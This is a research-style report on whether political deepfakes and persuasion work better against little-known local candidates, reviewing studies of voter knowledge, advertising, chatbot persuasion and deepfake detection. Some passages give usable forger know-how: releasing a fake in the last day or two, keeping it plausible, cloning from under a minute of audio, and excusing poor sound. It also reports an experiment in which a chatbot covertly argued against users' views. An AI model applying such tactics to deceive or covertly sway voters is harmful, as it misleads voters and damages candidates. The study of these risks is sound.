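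Voters sometimes know which party a candidate is aligned with even when the ballot is nonpartisan. Wisconsin's Supreme Court elections are officially nonpartisan, but among voters who had already picked a candidate in March 2026, about 83% of Republicans chose Lazar and 90% of Democrats chose Taylor. *How Partisan Are U.S. Local Elections?* (Conevska, Hirano and colleagues, 2025) analyses the 2020 ballots of more than 50 million voters in over 5,700 down-ballot contests. Voters' national party loyalties explained their choices very well in some local races and hardly at all in others, according to Poliscidata's summary of the work, *National Partisanship Dominates Some Local Races, Barely Explains Others*.

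In a primary, the ballot shows a party, but every candidate belongs to it, so the label doesn't help voters choose between them. This is why the candidates for governor of Wisconsin rank so low in the table, although they were seeking the most powerful office in the state. The figures exaggerate how little the eventual voters knew, because the poll was taken five months before the primary and included all registered voters, not only those likely to take part. Even so, voters can know less about candidates in a statewide primary than about a candidate for county office whose party is on the ballot.

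### Small towns and skipped contests

Eric Oliver, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, doubts that local voters are as ignorant as this evidence implies. In *Local Elections and the Politics of Small-Scale Democracy* (2012), he argues that the few people who vote in small places tend to be long-settled homeowners who follow local affairs and often know the candidates personally. Surveys of all adults would miss this, because most adults who can't name a councillor don't vote in council elections.

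National figures are consistent with such an electorate. In a survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 13% of Americans said they had attended a local government meeting in the past year, in person or online. In a town with that attendance rate where only a fifth of adults vote, attendees would make up almost two-thirds of voters if all of them voted. That is an upper limit, since some attendees surely don't vote and some people exaggerate their civic participation. But voters who have watched a candidate debate local issues at length don't need a party label to judge that candidate.

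Oliver's account fits most American municipalities. About three-quarters of them have fewer than 5,000 residents, but only a small minority of Americans live in places that small. In a county of 200,000 people, few voters can know a commissioner personally, and the others may struggle to find information about one. In Embold Research's *Annual Civic Information Needs Survey* (2026), 42% of 1,765 registered voters said it was difficult to get information about their city or town, while 26% said so about national news. The closure of local newspapers is one likely reason.

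People who know nothing about a race may be the easiest to mislead with a fake, but they may also leave that race blank. Cygnal's *Linking Turnout Likelihood to Candidate Awareness Among Self-Identified Likely Voters* supports this for primaries. In the polling firm's surveys of more than 107,000 people before the 2024 primaries, those who could name more candidates were more likely to vote. Knowing the names may not have made them vote, since keen voters also learn more names.

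In Wisconsin, however, only some of the uninformed voters would have skipped the race. In March 2026, 23% of independents planned not to vote in the Supreme Court race, compared with 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats. Among people certain to vote, 46% were still undecided, not much below the 53% among all registered voters. In Chicago's first school board election, in November 2024, more than half of the city's registered voters chose a candidate, so most people who turned out did not skip the contest. A year later, only one in ten adults could name their representative.

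How much voters know about the candidates probably depends partly on the election date. An election held on its own in April attracts mainly people who care about it, whereas a school board contest on a November ballot also gets votes from people who came to choose a president or senator. Voters are therefore likely to know least about candidates in nonpartisan contests that share a ballot with a high-profile race, have no incumbent running, and take place in districts too big for voters to know the candidates personally. Many elections for judges, county offices and big-city school boards fit that description, and crowded primaries for state office nearly do. A village council election in spring does not fit it, and neither does a state House race with party labels, even if hardly anyone can name either candidate.

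## Are people easier to persuade when they know little about a candidate?

A new video should affect a voter's opinion of a council candidate they heard of last week much more than their opinion of a president they have watched for ten years, because they have thousands of impressions of the president and almost none of the candidate. A standard statistical formula for updating beliefs shows how large this difference could be, and research on real campaigns gives some idea of how large it is.

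### A small model of a voter's opinion

Suppose a voter rates candidates from 0 to 10. The voter's opinion of a candidate has a mean, which is the voter's best guess, and a variance, which is larger the less sure the voter is. A message also implies a rating, and it has its own variance because a single message is an unreliable guide to a person. If both follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, a rational voter moves from the old rating towards the message's rating by this fraction of the distance:

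prior variance / (prior variance + message variance)

Suppose a voter rates both a famous candidate and an unknown one at 6, then sees an attack on each that implies a rating of 2. Each rating moves toward 2 by a fraction equal to the prior variance (the variance before the voter sees the message) divided by the sum of the prior variance and the message variance. Let the message variance be 4. The voter is nearly certain about the famous candidate, so the prior variance might be 0.25. The fraction is then 0.25/4.25, or about 6%, and the rating drops to about 5.8. For the unknown candidate, the prior variance might be 4, so the fraction is 4/8, or 50%, and the rating drops to 4.

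Each message makes the voter a little surer, so later messages change the voter's opinion less. After that attack, the variance for the unknown candidate falls from 4 to 2, and the next message moves the voter's rating only a third of the way towards the rating it implies. A favourable message implying a rating of 10 would raise the candidate from 4 back to 6. An unknown candidate is therefore easy to damage but also easy to rehabilitate, if someone delivers the reply.

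The voter may also suspect that a clip is fake. Suppose the voter thinks, before watching, that one clip in ten of this kind is a forgery, and that a forger is equally likely to invent any rating from 0 to 10. The clip is as damning as possible and implies a rating of 0. Such behaviour would be very surprising from a politician whom the voter confidently rates at 6, so forgery becomes the likelier explanation. The voter has less reason to be surprised by a stranger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these results:

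| | Famous candidate | Unknown candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the clip | 6 | 6 |
| Rating afterwards, if the voter never doubts the clip | 5.6 | 3 |
| Chance the voter gives, after watching, that the clip is genuine | 20% | 57% |
| Rating afterwards, allowing for doubt | 5.9 | 4.3 |

If the voter never doubts the clip, it does 8.5 times as much damage to the unknown candidate as to the famous one. If the voter can doubt it, the ratio rises to about 24. But familiarity gives no such extra protection against a mild fake. If the clip implies a rating of 4, the voter ends up just over 90% sure it is genuine, whichever candidate it shows.

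All these numbers are invented, and the model leaves out a lot. It assumes the voter pays attention and never forgets. It predicts ratings, not votes, and a voter who lowers a candidate's rating from 6 to 4 may still support that candidate if they rate the opponent at 1. A party label works like an earlier message about the candidate, so a voter who has seen one is already more certain than the model assumes.

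### Television advertising by level of office

Television advertising is a good way to test for this pattern because candidates for many offices use it and records show where and when each advertisement ran. If advertisements work by persuading people, they should have larger effects in races where voters know less about the candidates. If they instead work by getting one party's supporters to the polls, they should affect every race on the ballot about equally, since people who turn out can vote in all of them.

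The records from 2000 to 2018 cover more than 4,500 races: five presidential elections, 331 for the US Senate, 226 for governor, 3,859 for the US House and 237 for other statewide offices. Campaigns advertise where they expect to do well, so simply comparing counties with many and few advertisements would be misleading. Two research designs address this. One follows the same counties from election to election and removes the effects of anything happening across the state that year. The other compares neighbouring counties in the same state that lie on opposite sides of a television market boundary. People on the two sides are similar but get different stations, so they see different advertisements.

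The table shows how much a party's share of the two-party vote rose when it aired 100 more advertisements than its opponent in the last two months. The ranges cover the results of both designs. The last column shows the effect of moving from a very large deficit in airings to a very large lead, by the standards of each office.

| Office | Gain from 100 extra airings (percentage points) | Gain from a very large change in advantage (percentage points) |
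|---|---|---|
| President | 0.02–0.03 | 0.5 |
| US Senate | 0.04–0.06 | 1.0 |
| Governor | 0.06–0.09 | 1.35 |
| US House | 0.08–0.09 | 0.9 |
| State attorney general | 0.19–0.26 | 1.6 |
| State treasurer | 0.34–0.35 | 1.5 |

One airing of an advertisement in an obscure race, for state treasurer, had more than ten times the effect of one in a presidential race. The difference in the last column is only about threefold, because candidates for treasurer air far fewer advertisements.

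Persuasion explains the pattern better than turnout does. Advertisements for one office had no consistent effect on the results for other offices, and in the stricter comparison of neighbouring counties they did not change the balance of Democrats and Republicans who voted. In surveys, 100 extra advertisements reduced the share of people who couldn't say how liberal or conservative a candidate was. Compared with presidential races, this effect was about seven times as large in Senate races and about 16 times as large in House races.

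This is the best evidence for the first link in the claim, but the least prominent offices in the data are statewide ones, in races between a Democrat and a Republican. Voters usually know even less about candidates for a town council or school board, so the model predicts still larger effects there, but that prediction extrapolates beyond the data.

Campaigns' own tests show a similar but weaker pattern. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 617 video advertisements that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested on the commercial platform Swayable. About 500,000 participants each watched either a campaign advertisement or an unrelated public service video, then said how likely they were to vote for the candidate. In 2020, the average advertisement moved voting intentions by 1.2 points in down-ballot races and 0.8 points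 in the presidential race. In down-ballot races in 2018, the average was 2.3 points.

The 2018 figure is less reliable than the 2020 one. Some 2018 surveys let people answer "no opinion", and those who hadn't seen a campaign advertisement did so more often. The analysis dropped these answers, which may have biased the result. The 2020 gap, however, is less than half a point, and the margins of error overlap. Hewitt and colleagues also expect much smaller effects outside a survey, partly because opinions have time to drift back before people vote.

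The researchers also tested many features that might make an advertisement work, including a negative tone, appeals to anger and new facts about the candidate. Hardly any predicted success consistently from one set of elections to the next. So it would be a mistake to assume that a fake persuades people simply because it is nasty or makes them angry.

### Contests without a party label

Field experiments, in which campaigns contact some voters and not others, suggest that voters are harder to persuade. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 of these experiments with nine new ones. The campaigns used letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements. In the 40 earlier experiments, contact in the last two months before a general election changed about one vote in 800, though the data indicate that the effect could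 have been as large as about one in 175.

The average effect of campaign contact in general elections was close to zero at every level of government. This counts against the simple version of the claim that people are easier to persuade when they know little about a candidate, because voters know little about most candidates for a state legislature. Kalla and Broockman argue that voters close to a general election already know the candidates' parties and have heard both sides, so one more message gives them little reason to switch.

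Their results are quite different for contests where voters can't rely on a party label. Contact changed votes by an average of 3.2 percentage points in campaigns on ballot measures, where voters decide a policy directly, and by 4.5 points in primaries. The primary estimate is very rough, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data) from −1.4 to 10.4 points.

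The television results don't contradict these experiments. In a race for treasurer, 100 extra airings add about a third of a point, which is too small an effect for the combined experiments to detect or rule out. Only two of the experiments close to a general election tested television. Together, the two bodies of research suggest that a message persuades somewhat better when voters know little about the candidate, and that the lack of a party label helps it much more.

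If so, a fake of a state House candidate in November is unlikely to change many votes, even if the candidate is little known. Kat Wall's video of Angelia Orr was more likely to change votes because it appeared in a Republican primary. Nonpartisan elections for mayor or school board should resemble primaries in this respect, but the experiments that Kalla and Broockman collected provide much more evidence about ballot measures than about nonpartisan candidates.

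In *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) found two exceptions to the near-zero result in general elections. Contact many months before the vote often changed opinions immediately, but the change faded before election day. Campaigns also had some success when an opponent held unusually unpopular positions and the campaigns worked hard to find the voters who would care. Working America, the canvassing organisation behind the new experiments, ran early trials to learn which voters were persuadable and then concentrated on them. According to the paper, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race than ordinary targeting would have.

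The exception for unpopular positions matters for fakes because a forger can invent such a position, while a campaign normally has to wait for its opponent to say something that voters in the opponent's own party would hate. The forger would still have to find those voters, which took Working America large experiments and a lot of money.

Online advertising, the format closest to a fake that spreads on social media, has had little effect in general elections. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with digital advertisements shown more than 1.1 million times, and measured the Democratic vote share in each precinct. The effect was small, and the estimate was precise enough that a large effect is unlikely.

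### Evidence against the model

The most direct challenge to the idea that people are easier to persuade when they know little about a candidate comes from *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck repeated an experiment during the 2016 presidential campaign, testing 49 advertisements on 34,000 people in 59 comparisons between March and November. The average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale and voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points. The effect on voting intentions was too small to distinguish from zero.

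The researchers looked for conditions in which advertisements worked much better and found none. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and independents were no easier to persuade than party supporters. Effects were no larger during the primaries, when voters knew less about the candidates. If anything, advertisements changed favourability slightly more in the general election, the opposite of what the updating model predicts.

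However, these were all presidential advertisements. The primary candidates included Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, and voters already knew a great deal about all three by March 2016. In the model, the fraction is 6% for a candidate with a prior variance of 0.25 and 11% for one with a variance of 0.5. A difference between two such small effects would be hard to detect in an experiment. The study is strong evidence that presidential advertisements have small effects, but it included nobody as obscure as a candidate for county commission.

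### How quickly the effect fades

Real voters forget, unlike those in the updating model. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) measured how fast by matching daily records of television advertising to about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign and to a survey of 3,002 people before the 2006 midterms. The midterm data covered five races for governor, four for the Senate and 60 for the House.

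They estimated the effect of one candidate's advertisements reaching the average household twice a day while the other's reached it once. A day of this advantage shifted voting intentions that same day by about 0.5 points in the presidential race and about 2.5 points in the midterm races. The effect in the presidential race took about four days to halve, and a small part of it lasted at least six weeks. In the midterm races, it halved in one or two days and was nearly gone after five.

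Over a whole campaign, the two differences almost cancel out. Hill and colleagues estimate that the same advantage, held for six weeks, would be worth 2.9 points on election day in a presidential race and 2.6 points in the others. In a lower-level race, the votes it wins can be held only temporarily.

Their explanation is that people form opinions in two ways. Some voters judge a message when they see it and keep that judgement after they have forgotten the message. Others form an opinion only when asked, using whatever comes to mind, so their opinion changes once they forget the message. People are more likely to form opinions the second way when they don't care much about a race. The large immediate effect in low-profile races may therefore come partly from indifference as well as ignorance, and the part due to indifference would soon fade as voters forget the message.

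A rough calculation shows how much timing matters. If a message's effect starts at 2.5 points in a lower-level race and halves every day and a half, a message seen the day before the election would still have an effect of about 1.6 points. If the effect starts at 0.5 points in a presidential race and halves every four days, it would be about 0.4 points. A message seen a week before the election would have an effect of about 0.1 points in either race. Attacking the more obscure candidate would have a larger effect only if voters saw the message within the last five to six days before the vote.

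These short-lived opinions affect real votes. In county results from the 2000 presidential election, viewing an advertisement on the day before the vote had about 28 times as much effect as viewing one in the previous six weeks. In 2006, the Ohio Republican Deborah Pryce advertised far more than her opponent in the last week of her race for the US House. Hill and colleagues estimate that this advantage gained her about 2.2 points, give or take about a point, and she won by less than one.

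The best time to release a fake of a little-known candidate is the last day or two before the election, because the effect has no time to fade and the candidate has almost no time to reply. The fake recording of Paul Vallas in Chicago appeared about then. Daniel Wong's campaign posted its video of invented supporters eleven days before the election. An ordinary advertisement posted that early in such a race would have lost more than 99% of its effect by election day. But a last-day fake can't influence people who have already voted by post or at an early polling place.

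Voters may remember a scandalous clip longer than an advertisement about taxes. The effect would also fade more slowly if an opponent repeated the accusation in leaflets or a newspaper covered it for a week. The estimates for 2006 are uncertain because few of those races had much early advertising, so Hill and colleagues cannot rule out that some of the effect lasts.

### Persuasion by AI chatbots

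Newer experiments with AI chatbots have changed people's opinions much more than advertisements do, and some of them concern subjects on which people had few firm views. In *Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Rand, Pennycook and colleagues had chatbots argue for one side or the other in conversations with voters. The paper is one of two described in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026).

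In the 2024 US presidential race, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That is roughly four times the average effect of traditional advertisements in earlier presidential elections, according to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*. Chatbots moved opinions on legalising psychedelic drugs, the subject of a Massachusetts ballot measure, by about 10 to 14 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*.

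That gap fits the updating model, since people have thought far more about Donald Trump than about psychedelics. But the chatbots also moved ratings by about ten points in national elections in Canada and Poland, where the candidates were well known. American voters may be unusually set in their views of presidential candidates. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, and the effects had weakened but not disappeared a month later.

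Other studies confirm that chatbots are persuasive once people are talking to them. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on more than 19,000 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and champion debaters. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. Experts who had practised with a coaching tool could match it when the researchers limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths.

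Unlike a chatbot, a fake video can't answer a viewer's objections or produce twenty more arguments. It also has to reach viewers. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) separates persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most chatbot experiments pay participants to receive the message.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot platform that 3,160 people used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The researchers chose this policy partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a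 single conversation in which it openly tried to change their minds.

The open conversation shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 21 percentage points, while the eight weeks of quiet argument shifted it by 1 point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On a broader three-question measure, the quiet argument had a small detectable effect, about a tenth the size of the open conversation's.

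Poor reach explains part of the difference. Even after the researchers added prompts to steer conversations towards economics, 40% of the group never came across the arguments. But even if the other 60% accounted for the whole effect on the broader measure, they moved only about a sixth as far as people who had the open conversation. Most of them had met the arguments a few times in eight weeks, while trying to do something else.

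People usually scroll past a political fake or glance at it in a text message, which may be why the strong effects found in experiments are not yet obvious elsewhere. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for signs of large-scale AI persuasion outside studies and found none. Effects in small local races would be easy to miss, though, because hardly anyone polls them.

Velez and colleagues also checked whether people with weaker opinions were easier to persuade, which comes close to a direct test of the updating model. Quiet persuasion worked no better on people near the middle of the scale than on those with strong views. The open conversation may have moved people near the middle more, but that result depended on how the researchers analysed the data. The test is imperfect because a person can be fairly sure of a moderate opinion, and because the quiet chatbot's effect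 was so small that differences between groups would be hard to detect.

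## Is a fake of an unfamiliar person harder to recognise?

Even voters with weak opinions of a candidate may dismiss a fake once they recognise it. Researchers who compared fakes of familiar and unfamiliar people have variously found that familiarity helps people recognise them, that it hurts and that it makes no clear difference. The evidence therefore doesn't clearly support the common assumption that fakes of obscure candidates are harder to recognise because few voters know their real faces or voices.

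### Cloned voices

The best evidence that fakes of unfamiliar people are harder to recognise comes from *Hello, It's Me* (Wenger, Bronckers and colleagues, 2021). In the study, 200 American listeners heard pairs of recordings and said whether the same person was speaking in both. Some pairs combined a real recording of a person with a clone of their voice. Listeners said the clone was a different speaker 79.9% of the time when it imitated Trump or Michelle Obama, but only 50.0% when it imitated a stranger. Hearing up to two minutes of the stranger's real voice beforehand made no difference.

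Listeners could also answer "not sure", and about a third did, so that 50% doesn't necessarily mean they were guessing. They accepted the clone as the same speaker 17.3% of the time for strangers and 4.1% for the two famous people. But they were more suspicious of genuine recordings of the famous pair too, accepting 76.4% of them, compared with 90.9% for strangers.

How much familiarity helped therefore depends on what unsure voters would do. If they ignore a recording, only a "yes" counts as acceptance. Listeners said "yes" to genuine recordings more often than to clones, by 72 points for famous voices and 74 for strangers, so familiarity didn't help. If unsure voters half believe what they hear, only a firm "no" protects the candidate. Listeners said a firm "no" to clones more often than to genuine recordings, by 73 points for famous voices and 50 for strangers, so familiarity helped a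 lot.

In a similar experiment six years earlier, listeners rejected only about half of the clones of famous voices. Wenger and colleagues suggest that people may have become more aware of voice cloning since then.

Voice clones have also improved since 2021. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 ordinary people with software from ElevenLabs, the company whose tool produced the Biden robocall. Listeners judged a clone and a genuine recording to be the same person about 80% of the time. Other listeners, asked whether a single voice was real or AI-generated, recognised 60.8% of the clones, a false acceptance rate of about 39%. All the speakers were strangers to the listeners, so the results show how easily a forger can now imitate an unknown person, but not whether a famous person would be harder to imitate.

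Hope McVean, a doctoral student at Lancaster University, reports preliminary evidence against the assumption that a fake of an unfamiliar person is harder to recognise, in an article for CREST, a British centre for security research. The 120 listeners recognised 63% of the AI-generated samples of Trump's voice as fake, but about 73% of those of Linus Sebastian, a YouTuber with a smaller following. McVean suggests that some listeners relied on their opinion of Trump instead of the sound of the voice. One thought the speaker was an "idiot" and concluded that it must really be Trump.

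Sebastian is a lesser celebrity, though, and hardly comparable to a candidate for county commission. Two voices are also too few to separate the effect of fame from the quality of the clones, since the software may imitate Trump better.

San Segundo, López-Jareño and colleagues (2025), in *Human perception of audio deepfakes*, found no clear effect of familiarity. They asked 28 Spanish and 26 Japanese listeners to classify 80 clips, half of them ElevenLabs clones, as natural or artificial. Average accuracy was 59.11%. For clips from celebrity interviews, listeners also said whether they knew the voice. Knowing it made no significant difference to the Japanese listeners' accuracy. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, report that the Spanish group was right 76.7% of the time about familiar voices and 73.9% about unfamiliar ones.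 That difference is not significant either, but with so few listeners the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from familiarity.

Some Spanish listeners used what they knew about a speaker. One noticed that a man who speaks Andalusian Spanish had a Castilian accent in the clip. Listeners mentioned regional accents six times and judged the clip correctly each time. A council candidate's old neighbours might notice the same kind of mistake, but someone who moved to town last year might not.

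Familiarity may help less when people have no reason to suspect a fake. Wenger and colleagues also interviewed 14 students over Zoom with the cameras off. One of the two interviewers spoke only through a clone of their own voice. All 14 answered the clone's questions, opened a website when it asked them to and gave it their student ID numbers. Half knew the interviewer's voice at least slightly. The researchers had told ten of the students that the interviewer was unwell, which made the poor sound seem normal. A political forger could use a similar excuse, such as a bad phone line.

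### Faces

*You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes* (Arisoy, Huq and colleagues, 2026) compared videos of familiar and barely familiar people. The 24 participants each watched 104 silent clips, which averaged about 13 seconds. The familiar people were celebrities such as Tom Cruise, Barack Obama and Donald Trump. The barely familiar people were three unnamed actors, whom the researchers introduced with a short video.

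After each clip, participants said whether it showed the person in question. The researchers counted a "yes" as accepting the clip as authentic. They had not told participants that the study was about deepfakes.

Familiarity seemed to make participants easier to fool. They accepted 31.94% of the fakes of familiar people as genuine, compared with 20.37% for barely familiar people. But they also rejected 28.24% of the genuine clips of barely familiar people, compared with 9.61% for familiar people.

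Suppose viewers see 100 fakes and 100 genuine clips of familiar people. At these rates, they would accept 32 fakes and reject 10 genuine clips, making 42 mistakes. With barely familiar people, they would accept 20 fakes and reject 28 genuine clips, making 48 mistakes. So they would accept fewer fakes of people they barely knew but be slightly worse at telling real from fake. Accepting fewer fakes doesn't necessarily mean better detection, because someone who rejected every clip would accept no fakes without detecting anything. Arisoy and colleagues also describe the effect of familiarity as a shift in the direction of errors.

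The voice experiment shows a shift in the opposite direction:

| Share of recordings that people accepted | Familiar person | Unfamiliar or barely familiar person |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine voices (Wenger and colleagues) | 76.4% | 90.9% |
| Cloned voices (Wenger and colleagues) | 4.1% | 17.3% |
| Genuine faces (Arisoy and colleagues) | 90.4% | 71.8% |
| Fake faces (Arisoy and colleagues) | 31.9% | 20.4% |

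Familiarity with the person made listeners more suspicious but viewers more trusting. In both experiments, the difference in false acceptance came more from how readily people said "yes" than from how well they told real from fake.

If the result for faces carried over to elections, voters would be quicker to doubt videos of obscure candidates, whether genuine or fake. A council member filmed taking a bribe could more easily deny it, and voters might be less likely to believe an honest candidate's campaign video.

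But this inference is doubtful because participants had to say whether a face belonged to somebody they had only just seen for the first time. Those who rejected a genuine clip of Person 2 may only have forgotten what Person 2 looked like. A video of a council candidate on Facebook normally comes with the candidate's name, and a voter who has never seen the candidate has no reason to think the video shows somebody else.

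The experiment also included only three barely familiar people, so one unusually recognisable actor could have changed the result. The clips were silent, so participants could not use the voice or the words. Many clips came from Celeb-DF, a collection of deepfakes published in 2020, and newer fakes are more convincing.

The fakes of the most famous people may have been better, because software had more footage of them to learn from. Celeb-DF reduces this problem by using the same method for all its celebrities. However, the researchers also collected clips from YouTube, where the quality of the fakes was hardest to control, and familiarity had its largest effect in those clips.

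A familiar face may also make people overconfident. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (Chen and Goh, 2026), 195 people aged 21 to 40 watched short clips of public figures. They correctly identified 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the genuine clips, but were equally confident about both. When they said they had relied on prior knowledge of the person or event, they identified only 61% of the deepfakes, compared with 84% when they said they had relied on visible features such as irregularities in the face.

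This doesn't prove that prior knowledge misled them, because they may have relied on it when they couldn't see anything wrong with the face. The clips also included no unknown people, so Chen and Goh could not test whether viewers are less overconfident about strangers.

For still pictures, familiarity may hardly matter because the fakes are so good. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026) reports that in many earlier experiments, untrained people did little better than guess on high-quality fake faces. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, report that people cannot reliably spot the fakes even when they know the face. Even a Multnomah County voter who knew Julia Brim-Edwards well might have taken the altered picture of her for an unflattering photograph.

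### Whether the words fit the politician

Knowing a politician's opinions could help a voter spot a fake even if the face and voice were perfect. Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber (2025) tested this in *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* with videos of Nancy Pelosi. Each of 601 Americans watched either a genuine video or one of three deepfakes. In the plausible deepfake, Pelosi said that Democrats and Republicans should come closer together. In one implausible deepfake she attacked her own party, and in the other she praised the Republicans. The researchers then asked viewers for their thoughts on the video, without mentioning fakes or credibility.

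In their comments, 69.6% of viewers accepted the plausible deepfake as authentic, compared with 38.5% for the implausible ones. About 11% doubted the plausible video or were sure it was fake, compared with 39% for the implausible videos. A mismatch with Pelosi's known views was a common reason for doubting the implausible videos (47.1%) but a rare one for doubting the plausible video (5.8%). In an earlier Dutch experiment by the same researchers, most people also doubted a deepfake because it differed so much from the politician's previous statements.

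So being well known protects a politician mainly from fakes that are out of character. A forger who stays close to Pelosi's real views can fool most viewers. Some viewers of the plausible deepfake noticed something odd but thought that Pelosi was insincere, reading a script or speaking under duress. They used their opinion of the politician to make sense of a fake, as did the listener who thought he or she had recognised Trump by his stupidity.

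This fits the updating model, which also predicts that voters will more readily believe an extreme clip of a candidate they don't know. Hameleers and colleagues did not test this prediction, but they suggest studying less well-known politicians in future research.

A party label can partly make up for not knowing the candidate. Voters who know only that a state House candidate is a Republican may still suspect a fake if the candidate appears to praise the Democrats. In a nonpartisan race, voters may not know which views would be surprising.

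Some statements, such as an on-camera confession to fraud, would seem suspicious even to voters who know nothing about the candidate. Obscurity is therefore most likely to make a fake harder to recognise when the statement would be believable from most candidates but not from this one, such as a school board candidate's promise to close a school they have spent years defending. Parents who have followed the dispute would notice the contradiction, but most other voters would not.

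The experiments on faces and voices largely left out this kind of knowledge. Arisoy and colleagues used silent clips. San Segundo and colleagues made every clone repeat the exact words of a genuine recording and avoided political or controversial material. This made sense for studying faces and voices separately, but the results probably understate how much familiarity helps when a forger invents a shocking statement.

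### Whether a forger can find enough footage

Little-known candidates have fewer recordings for a forger to copy, which might protect them, but the protection is weak for voices because cloning takes little audio. San Segundo and colleagues needed only one to two minutes of audio to make each clone. Wenger and colleagues used 30 seconds in their listening test, and Barrington and colleagues used each speaker's responses to two prompts. A candidate who has given one recorded speech or posted one campaign video has probably supplied enough audio for a clone.

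Hours of recordings may not make a clone much better either. Wenger and colleagues tested their clones on voice-recognition software and found that extra samples stopped helping at fewer than ten short phrases. Sound quality mattered much more. When they added noise to the source recordings, none of the clones fooled the software. A recording from the back of a school gym might have been useless to a forger in 2021, though newer tools may handle noise better.

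These experiments don't show how much footage a convincing video needs, but Kat Wall's fake video of Angelia Orr suggests that a single interview may be enough.

A voice clone of an unknown candidate may only need to sound like a real person of about the right age and sex, whereas a clone of Trump has to match a voice that almost everyone knows. If no recording of the candidate existed, a forger could use any suitable voice, and only people who had met the candidate would be likely to notice.

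## How much does a deepfake damage the politician it shows?

The number of viewers a deepfake fools is a poor measure of the damage, because people may believe it without thinking less of the politician, or think less of the politician despite knowing it is fake. Researchers therefore show some people a fake and others a genuine clip or nothing, then compare the two groups' opinions of the politician. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, found eight studies in which deepfakes measurably changed people's beliefs, but only two concerned attitudes towards the politician shown. Other experiments have mostly found modest damage, nearly always to politicians already known to most of the country.

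### Fakes of nationally known politicians

The largest experiment used invented scandals about Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts senator who had run for the Democratic presidential nomination. For *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) hired a professional impersonator and surveyed 5,724 Americans in autumn 2020. Participants scrolled through an imitation news feed about the Democratic primary. Some saw a fake scandal presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or an obvious comedy sketch. Others saw an ordinary attack advertisement or no attack.

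According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* (2024), the video convinced 42% of its viewers that the scandal was real, compared with 44% for the audio and 42% for the text. In an early version of the paper, which Nieman Lab covered, people who saw the video rated Warren 4.5 points lower on a scale from 0 to 100 than people who saw no attack. WashU reports that the attack advertisement did about as much harm as the deepfake.

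In the early version, viewers of the video rated Warren 2.9 points lower than readers of the text did, a gap just short of statistical significance. The margin of error runs from about six points lower to almost no difference. So the experiment shows that the video isn't hugely more damaging than the text, but it doesn't show that the two are equally harmful.

For *Do (Microtargeted) Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (2020), Dobber, Metoui and colleagues used about 25 hours of footage to make a five-second clip in which a leading Christian Democrat jokes about the crucifixion. They showed the fake to about half of their 278 Dutch participants and the original interview to the rest. The fake lowered the politician's average rating from 4.62 to 4.31 on a seven-point scale. Of the 84 people who found it somewhat hard to believe, only 12 said it looked manipulated.

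Opinion of the politician's party was not significantly lower among people who saw the fake (4.46 on a scale from 0 to 10) than among those who didn't (4.76). But the sample was small, and the true effect could be anything from a loss of about 0.85 points to a gain of about 0.25, so the fake may have hurt opinion of the party too.

Dobber and colleagues expected the joke to upset Christians most, but opinions of the politician fell most clearly among people with no religion. People who had voted for his party hardly changed their opinion of him, except for a very religious group who thought less of him after seeing the fake. That group had only 24 members.

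Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, compared ways of spreading the false claim that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, gave preference to Christian refugees. They divided 802 Austrians into four groups. One group saw a genuine interview clip with a false caption, another saw a cheap fake that spliced in her words from other interviews, and a third saw a deepfake with an impersonator's voice. The fourth saw the genuine clip with an accurate caption.

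| What participants saw | Rating of von der Leyen's integrity (1–7) | Belief in the false claim about her (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine clip, accurate caption | 4.06 | 3.47 |
| Genuine clip, false caption | 3.85 | 3.87 |
| Cheap fake | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| Deepfake | 3.54 | 4.01 |

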